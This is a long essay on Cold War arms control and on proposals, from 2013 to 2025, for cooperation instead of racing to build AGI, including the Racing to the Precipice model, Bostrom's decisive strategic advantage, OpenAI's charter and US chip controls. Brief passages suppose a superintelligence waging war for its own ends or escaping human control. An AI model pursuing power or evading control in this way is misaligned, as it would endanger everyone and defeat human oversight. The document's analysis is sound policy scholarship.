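The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze both sides' long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

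Limiting a defence, though it may seem perverse, clearly illustrates the security dilemma. If one side could shield its cities, the other would have to build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, it might also fear that its rival would strike first and rely on the shield to stop the missiles fired in retaliation.

Each government used satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. An American proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to better satellites, which let each government count the other's silos without sending anyone into the country.

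Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), argues that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. Having several aims made it easier to get officials who disagreed about the purpose to support the same text, and it left room to compete elsewhere. SALT limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile.

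### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was the first to abolish a class of nuclear missile, land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. These missiles were small and travelled on trucks, often at night, so neither country could keep count of them by satellite. Verifying the treaty therefore required inspectors, whom Soviet governments had refused to admit for forty years.

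In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, and the Soviet side refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would also have let Soviet inspectors into American factories working on stealth aircraft.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators agreed on a narrower way to check compliance. Inspectors would visit listed sites, watch the missiles being destroyed and keep a permanent post outside one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide a few missiles, but not enough to matter much.

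Coe and Vaynman argue that better design made inspection safe enough to accept in this case. Another part of the explanation is that the Soviet leadership had changed its mind about the danger. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and his colleagues concluded that secrecy did more to hide the army's incompetence than to protect the country. Their predecessors were unlikely to have reached the same view. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives more weight to such changes, arguing that uncertainty from a new leadership or unrest at home can make arms control possible.

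The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile.

### The germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire category of weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, judging that they added little to its nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries could copy them. It therefore saw little to lose from a ban without inspections.

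The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, because without inspections the American disarmament, though real, looked to them like a trick.

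In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992. The programme had continued while Gorbachev was opening missile sites to American inspectors.

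Critics of arms control emphasize such cases. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This case gives the argument some support. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments pressed Gorbachev in private and did not publicize the matter, partly to avoid weakening him.

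Inspections might not have caught everything, since the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines also grows them for weapons. A Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the ABM Treaty, was easier to detect. It was the size of a large building, and American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was finished. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to tear down the station.

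### Who persuaded whom

Scientists contributed to several of these agreements. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with a meeting of 22 scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash, brought together researchers from both sides who also advised their governments. In the 1960s American participants argued there that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Most Soviet officials found this absurd at first. At a summit in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

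The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the fullest account of this influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that the Soviet system was hard for outsiders to enter, but once an idea reached the leader through someone he trusted, few people could block it. In the United States, anyone could lobby Congress or talk to the press, but dozens of officials and legislators could stop a proposal.

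His best example is Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and had met many American scientists. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 Velikhov's Academy of Sciences signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to let American seismologists monitor the main Soviet test site. American diplomats had sought such access for decades. By July the seismologists were recording ground tremors in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the site.

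The experiment showed, a year and a half before the INF Treaty, that Soviet leaders would accept foreign monitors on their soil. It did not stop American testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. This fits Evangelista's theory quite well, since the scientists won over Gorbachev but had no equally powerful ally in Washington.

Others doubt that the scientists mattered so much. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that a failing economy left Gorbachev little choice but to retreat, and that he would have found arguments for doing so even without the scientists. Historians who admire Ronald Reagan credit his military build-up. A narrower dispute concerns why, in February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making an INF deal conditional on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme. Evangelista stresses the advice of scientists, including the dissident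 physicist Andrei Sakharov, but a memorandum in the archives shows that Gorbachev's political adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged this step. The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* (2016) that the US government contained scientists' opposition to nuclear weapons by drawing them into technical arguments on its own terms.

The economic argument explains why the Soviet Union wanted to spend less, but not why it let in foreign seismologists. It is hard to find a better explanation for the monitoring than Evangelista's, but scientists were one of several influences on the end of the arms race as a whole.

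Scientists could also hinder arms control. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, helped persuade his government to use modern genetics in germ weapons. In the 1980s Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to renounce such weapons, found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed. He later led the team that disproved this claim by showing that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

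Mass protest had a more indirect effect. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in October 1983 even more people marched across Western Europe against new American missiles. The United States deployed the missiles anyway, and the British and West German leaders who supported them had won elections that year. But European opposition was one reason Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles. Several of his advisers liked the proposal because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted it in 1987, it was hard for the United States to refuse because the proposal had been its own.

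### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace, a political scientist, tried to answer this question with data in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He measured how fast both sides' military spending had been growing before each of 99 serious disputes between great powers since 1816. If the combined growth passed a set threshold, he counted it as an arms race.

| | Became a war | Did not | Share that became wars |
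|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race beforehand | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Much of this apparently overwhelming result came from the way he counted. He entered each pair of warring countries separately, and the two world wars each involved many pairs, so a few large wars supplied most of his 26 cases. A pair could also pass his threshold when only one of the two countries was arming very fast.

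In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl recoded the data. He merged disputes that belonged together, and counted a mutual build-up only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. Three of the twelve disputes that met this test became wars (25%), compared with ten of the 74 others (about 14%). One fewer war in the first group would have nearly closed the gap. Most of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

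Later studies reached conclusions in between. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) found that build-ups made escalation more likely among great powers before 1945, but found no such link afterwards, when several had nuclear weapons. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races before looking for disputes, which avoided a weakness of the earlier work. It found that rivals in an arms race were more likely both to get into disputes and to go to war.

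The evidence supports a moderate link between arms races and war before 1945, far weaker than the one in Wallace's table. It doesn't establish that the weapons cause the wars. Countries that expect to fight each other buy weapons, so an arms race may result from the same hostility that leads to war. If so, limiting the weapons would save money without making anyone much safer.

There is very little data on nuclear rivals. In these studies, the Cuban missile crisis counts as a dispute that did not become a war. On its most dangerous day, American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain, who could not reach Moscow and thought war might have begun, wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

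## The first arguments for cooperation on general AI, 2013 to 2021

The superpowers agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after they had built thousands of them. In 2013 nobody knew how to build AGI and few governments took the idea seriously, so a handful of philosophers and researchers began to ask whether rivals in AI could reach an agreement much earlier.

### Tomasik's essay

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, wrote the 2013 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk. He expected governments to join the race because AGI would threaten national security, and because the American government had a good record on large technical projects when it tried hard. His examples were the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He could think of three ways private developers might stay in control. AI might improve too suddenly for any government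 to notice in time, the developers might hide, or they might move to a country that would leave them alone.

Tomasik thought that if whoever built the first AGI could take over the world, teams racing to build it would have a strong reason to skip safety work that slowed them down. He also expected hostility between countries to affect what the AI was built to do. Some researchers hoped to design an AI that would act on what all of humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik thought that in a new Cold War, an American team would struggle to justify including the wishes of the Chinese.

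Most of his remedies were existing proposals for preventing war, such as stronger international institutions, better-enforced non-proliferation treaties, trade, democracy and research on how arms races start. He called verification the historical weak point of arms control. He also hoped for less nationalism, since Americans and Chinese who did not care which government won would have no reason to race. In the long run he favoured some form of world government.

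Tomasik doubted that a donor could change much, because many people already work for world peace and the cheapest opportunities may be gone. He quoted Ted Greenwood, a scholar of arms control, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build at the time. Greenwood later thought the INF Treaty more significant, but even that treaty only banned one use of an existing technology.

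Some readers of the original forum version of the Center on Long-Term Risk essay doubted that governments could check each other's compliance. One pointed out that a secret AGI project might need only a few programmers in a few rooms. The economist James Miller quoted a scenario from his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), in which an American president considers offering China mutual monitoring but realises that each side would show the other a decoy and continue the real project in secret. This objection is weaker in 2026, because the leading models need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Tomasik thought two governments at least had a chance of reaching a treaty, while a dozen unregulated companies might have none.

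### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had put the argument about haste into mathematical form two months earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

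Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care which team succeeds, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being reckless. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. This rarely changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but if they range only up to 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one.

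Suppose μ is 2, enmity is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. The outcome depends on what the teams know. In each case, the model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.1/μ, or five percentage points, which is worth about 0.05 to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now run an extra 10% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, so the cut gains it nothing. In general, teams without information choose s = μ/(en), capped at 1.

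If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. In this example, s is c/2, so the stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker team chooses 0.55. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Suppose the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, for a score of 0.8. The weaker team could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3. It would prefer a 30% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at zero. The stronger team can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1, the most the weaker team can reach even with no precautions. In general, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team.

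With enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, the same rule gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.4 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the weaker team does not try to win.

These are the average chances of disaster over all possible capabilities when μ is 2.

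| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because teams accept more danger when losing would be worse. Extra teams also raise it. Without information about capabilities, a team in a field of five wins only one time in five, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own lower safety. Yet cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as it would in a field of two. When all capabilities are known, a larger field also tends to leave the leader with a smaller lead.

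Teams usually take more dangerous risks when they know how strong they and their rivals are, because they can tell when doing so would help them. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that could be careful and still win. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Openness can also help when enmity and μ are both low. With both at 0.5, the risk is 78% for two teams that know only their own capabilities and 67% if they also know each other's.

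The result about knowledge need not contradict Sarah Kreps's view that an open race would be more stable, because Kreps is concerned with states that misjudge each other and go to war, while the model includes only accidents. The result is also no reason to oppose verification. Teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities but cannot make their own precautions depend on a rival's. If all the teams agreed to full safety and could check that the others complied, the risk in the model would be zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with merging teams, sharing discoveries and favouring kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

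Nobody can measure μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only developers who ignore safety run the risk. Shared harm is the better assumption for a loss of control over superintelligence. The 2019 paper's assumption is closer to the case of a faulty product that ruins its maker, where a company has more reason to be careful even without an agreement.

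### Bostrom's case for collaboration

Nick Bostrom, one of the model's three authors, included it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), along with a longer argument for collaboration. The book also made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term, by which Bostrom meant a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

In his account, whether any project gains such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. In past races for important technologies, that lead was usually between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the transition to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably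 go through it together. A transition lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome.

A leader might also decline to use its advantage, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought such restraint was less likely with superintelligence, partly because the AI could make taking control much less risky. This holds only if superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, which James Fearon doubts.

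Bostrom argued that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more money and time for safety, make violent conflict less likely, let researchers share ideas about how to control AI, and spread the benefits more widely. He thought rivals should commit early, while none of them knew who would win. The gains from superintelligence could be so large that a modest share would satisfy almost anyone, so a guaranteed tenth would be better than a one-in-ten chance of having it all. He suggested that companies could sign a "windfall clause", a promise to share any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* later added this idea to the model from *Racing to the Precipice* and found that companies would often benefit from signing.

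In a later revision of his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik objected to the point about sharing ideas, because rivals who keep their safety research secret also keep their other research secret, which slows all of them down. He was unsure whether secrecy was good or bad on balance. The argument about sharing the gains works only on people who want wealth. A government that wants more power than its rival cannot get it by sharing power equally.

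### The first pledges

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought AI researchers and executives together at Asilomar in California. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Their signatures showed that leading developers accepted the argument about haste, at least in public. The principle did not define corner-cutting or commit anyone to a particular action, so it would be hard to prove that a signatory had broken it.

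OpenAI made a more specific promise in its charter, which it published in April 2018 and, according to Willison (2026), has left unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI wrote that it worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

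In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was promising to act as if it had no enmity towards a careful rival, and to reduce the number of teams by one. This would make a race safer if OpenAI kept its word. But the charter names nobody outside the company to decide whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI, and two leading developers could each sincerely believe that the other was reckless. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocating safety would not be enough, so OpenAI would probably be close to AGI itself when the clause required it to stop.

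OpenAI has kept the charter, but it is unclear whether it would act on the clause. Its December 2024 proposal to restructure its business did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to oppose the plan, insisted that the new company adopt the charter as its guiding principles, and OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had criticised the original proposal, welcomed this concession but pointed out that the clause does not legally bind the new company, because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation.

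In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that they do not mention stepping aside for another project. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This would allow a joint pause, but the principles do not specify what would trigger one or require OpenAI to give way to anyone.

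In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and explain how it has prepared to carry it out. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry. They also credited commercial competition with driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power.

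### Can talk of a race start one?

By the time OpenAI published its charter, politicians had begun to describe AI as a contest between nations. In July 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes people feel insecure and leaves less room for careful discussion of how to develop AI and who should benefit. It can also start a race if countries take each other's rhetoric as evidence of intent. They urged AI researchers to challenge this language and to describe AI as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit.

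The Cold War offers an example of what they feared. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union, though the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's administration soon learned that the gap did not exist, but still built about a thousand new land-based missiles.

Advocates of cooperation risk encouraging a race by warning about one. A friend told Tomasik that his essay might lead governments to start racing earlier, and he consulted two people privately before posting it. He also considered promoting international cooperation without giving AI as the reason. In the version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he explains why he decided that openness was probably safe. He reasoned that films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, that governments could not verify limits on a technology they did not understand,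 and that governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would have more time to negotiate.

He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 account of a conversation at the West Point military academy. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff whether the American government might block the development of advanced AI because of its dangers. They agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

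The West Point conversation supports Tomasik, because officers can evidently work out the logic of a race on their own. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were more worried about leaders who announce that they intend to win, and Tomasik's reasons do little to answer that concern. The effect of such announcements is hard to test, because governments that already distrust each other are the most likely to talk about winning, and that distrust may cause both the talk and the race.

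### Cooperation between companies

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were working with OpenAI at the time, looked at companies instead of states in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses sales and has to pay damages. These pressures are weaker for advanced AI. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, regulators know less than the companies they oversee, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Each company may then do less safety work than it would if it could count on its competitors to do the same.

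They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Companies need to trust that the others will cooperate. It also helps if they gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by cheating a cooperative rival, and expect a bad result if nobody cooperates. The last four conditions reduce how much trust they need. In the earlier stag hunt, those four outcomes were worth 7, 0, 6 and 3, and a company had to be at least 75% confident that the other would cooperate. Raising either of the first two values by two points, or lowering either of the last two by the same amount, reduces that threshold to 50%.

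They recommended correcting false beliefs about how competitors behave, doing joint research on shared safety problems, opening more of the development process to outside scrutiny and rewarding companies that meet high standards. These steps are easier to accept than OpenAI's clause because none of them requires a company to stop building, but they are also easier to abandon. Joint research and published standards build trust when companies are already inclined to cooperate, but they do little to restrain a company that expects to win outright. The paper remained influential, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a race model, cites it alongside *Racing to the Precipice*.

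Competition law is another obstacle, since it exists largely to stop deals between rival companies. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals of this kind, including OpenAI's clause, under European law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They found that several could cause legal problems, though companies could reduce many of them through careful design. An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than joint safety research because it looks more like a cartel that restricts supply.

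### A joint project or a peace treaty

Some writers wanted governments to end the rivalry altogether. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) argued that mutually assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that kept the Cold War from turning nuclear, would not be enough in a world with AGI. A hostile state could use AGI to ruin a rival's economy or shut down its power grid without firing a missile. They proposed that countries jointly fund what would be the world's only AGI project, under a new UN agency.

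Their model was the International Space Station, on which the United States and Russia have worked together since the 1990s. But the station gives neither country much military advantage, and the partnership began after the Cold War. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy think AGI could give a state an incalculable advantage, so the Baruch Plan is a closer precedent. A joint project would also have to deal with hackers and other private groups, which they worry might build AGI outside any government's control.

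Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, warned of the danger of developing superintelligence in a world where war is still normal. A state might use a superintelligence to fight for global domination, or the superintelligence might go to war for its own ends. Draper therefore wanted countries to sign a universal peace treaty that would help end current wars and prevent new ones. The wider proposal included a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI.

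Countries have tried something similar before. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, Germany, Italy, Japan and many other states renounced war as an instrument of policy, and the Second World War began eleven years later. The UN Charter already prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the 1928 pact gradually made conquest illegitimate and so helped make it rarer after 1945. If they are right, a new peace treaty might do some good over several decades. It would be much less useful in the situation Draper fears most, because a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage within months would have little reason to rely on that rival's promise of peace.

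## Governments adopt the aim of winning, 2022 to 2025

China's national AI plan of July 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It also called for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) and a full set of laws and ethical rules. None of these targets required AGI. American companies and defence officials still treated the plan as the start of a contest, and some of them had a commercial interest in doing so.

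Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea spread. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting work on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and that the government tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment.

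### Chip export controls

For years the United States had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make advanced chips.

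Officials justified the controls mainly by citing the military uses of AI. Fear of losing a race to AGI was also part of the motive, according to Transformer, and that fear grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Many in the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently.

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast they exchange data with other chips. The second mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made versions of its best chips with the same computing speed but a data rate just below the threshold, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test, which brought both chips under the ban.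 Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less computing power but enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further. Its "diffusion rule" capped sales of AI chips to most countries and for the first time restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. It had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April but decided to allow them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

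### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) urged Congress, which the commission advises, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much higher standard.

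One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's full report, nearly 800 pages long, contains no evidence for this. It mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend the race, and its recommendations do not cover how to keep AGI under control. The missile build-up over the "missile gap" of 1960 also went ahead on poor evidence.

Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), based on an interview with two other commissioners, described a broad desire in both parties to beat China. But Congress did not create the programme. A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened instead by proposing a single agency to stop China from evading export controls and sanctions.

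### DeepSeek and "Winning the Race"

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It came close to matching o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. In 2023, Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* had put Chinese language models one to three years behind American ones. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

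People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's success. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said it vindicated the president's decision to revoke Biden's AI executive order, which he thought had hamstrung American companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for stricter chip controls. DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 rule, so its success is stronger evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than that controls can't work. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo and had never been money.

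The Trump administration published its own strategy, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Its premise is that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan recommends removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American chips, models and software to allies. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

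But the meaning of "winning" had changed. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. Selling chips to China could serve that goal by keeping Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier, but it would also help China compete to build AGI. The administration never settled which goal it was pursuing, which probably explains much of its back and forth over the H20 chip.

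Companies also used the race as an argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* later estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the safety rules under discussion would cost developers 1% to 2%. That would reduce the US lead to about 9.8 times. The estimate does not apply to a long pause by one country alone, which hardly anyone was proposing.

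### The case for winning

The most influential argument for racing was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 that predicted AGI by about 2027. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that the United States must reach superintelligence first.

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that a modest lead in technology can decide a war. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent systems to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thought the leading country might even be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with swarms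 of tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors. James Fearon doubts this, and if he is right, a country that comes second would still be safe from conquest.

Aschenbrenner also thought China could catch up. It was already making chips that he judged only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and in ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It lacked the best algorithms, but he considered security at American laboratories so weak that China could steal them.

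Aschenbrenner argued that it matters who wins because a dictatorship with advanced AI could last indefinitely. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A ruler with obedient robots, and AI systems that could check every citizen for disloyalty, would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. Aschenbrenner wrote that his objection to a dictatorship winning did not rest only on democracies having better values. He did not know what the right values were, and wanted a world that could still discover and correct its mistakes.

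A lead would also make the work safer, in his view. Controlling superintelligence might require a six-month pause at a critical moment, or a large share of a developer's computing power. A country can do that without losing its lead if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this point, because the leading team in its model chooses more safety when its lead is larger. But if the United States speeds up and China responds by speeding up as much, the lead is no larger and both have less time. Better laboratory security and controls on chips can widen the lead without speeding up American development, so the safety argument supports those measures better than it supports haste.

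Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that by the time both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. An agreement to hold back superintelligence would be more like one to abolish nuclear weapons, since the first country to break it could overpower the others.

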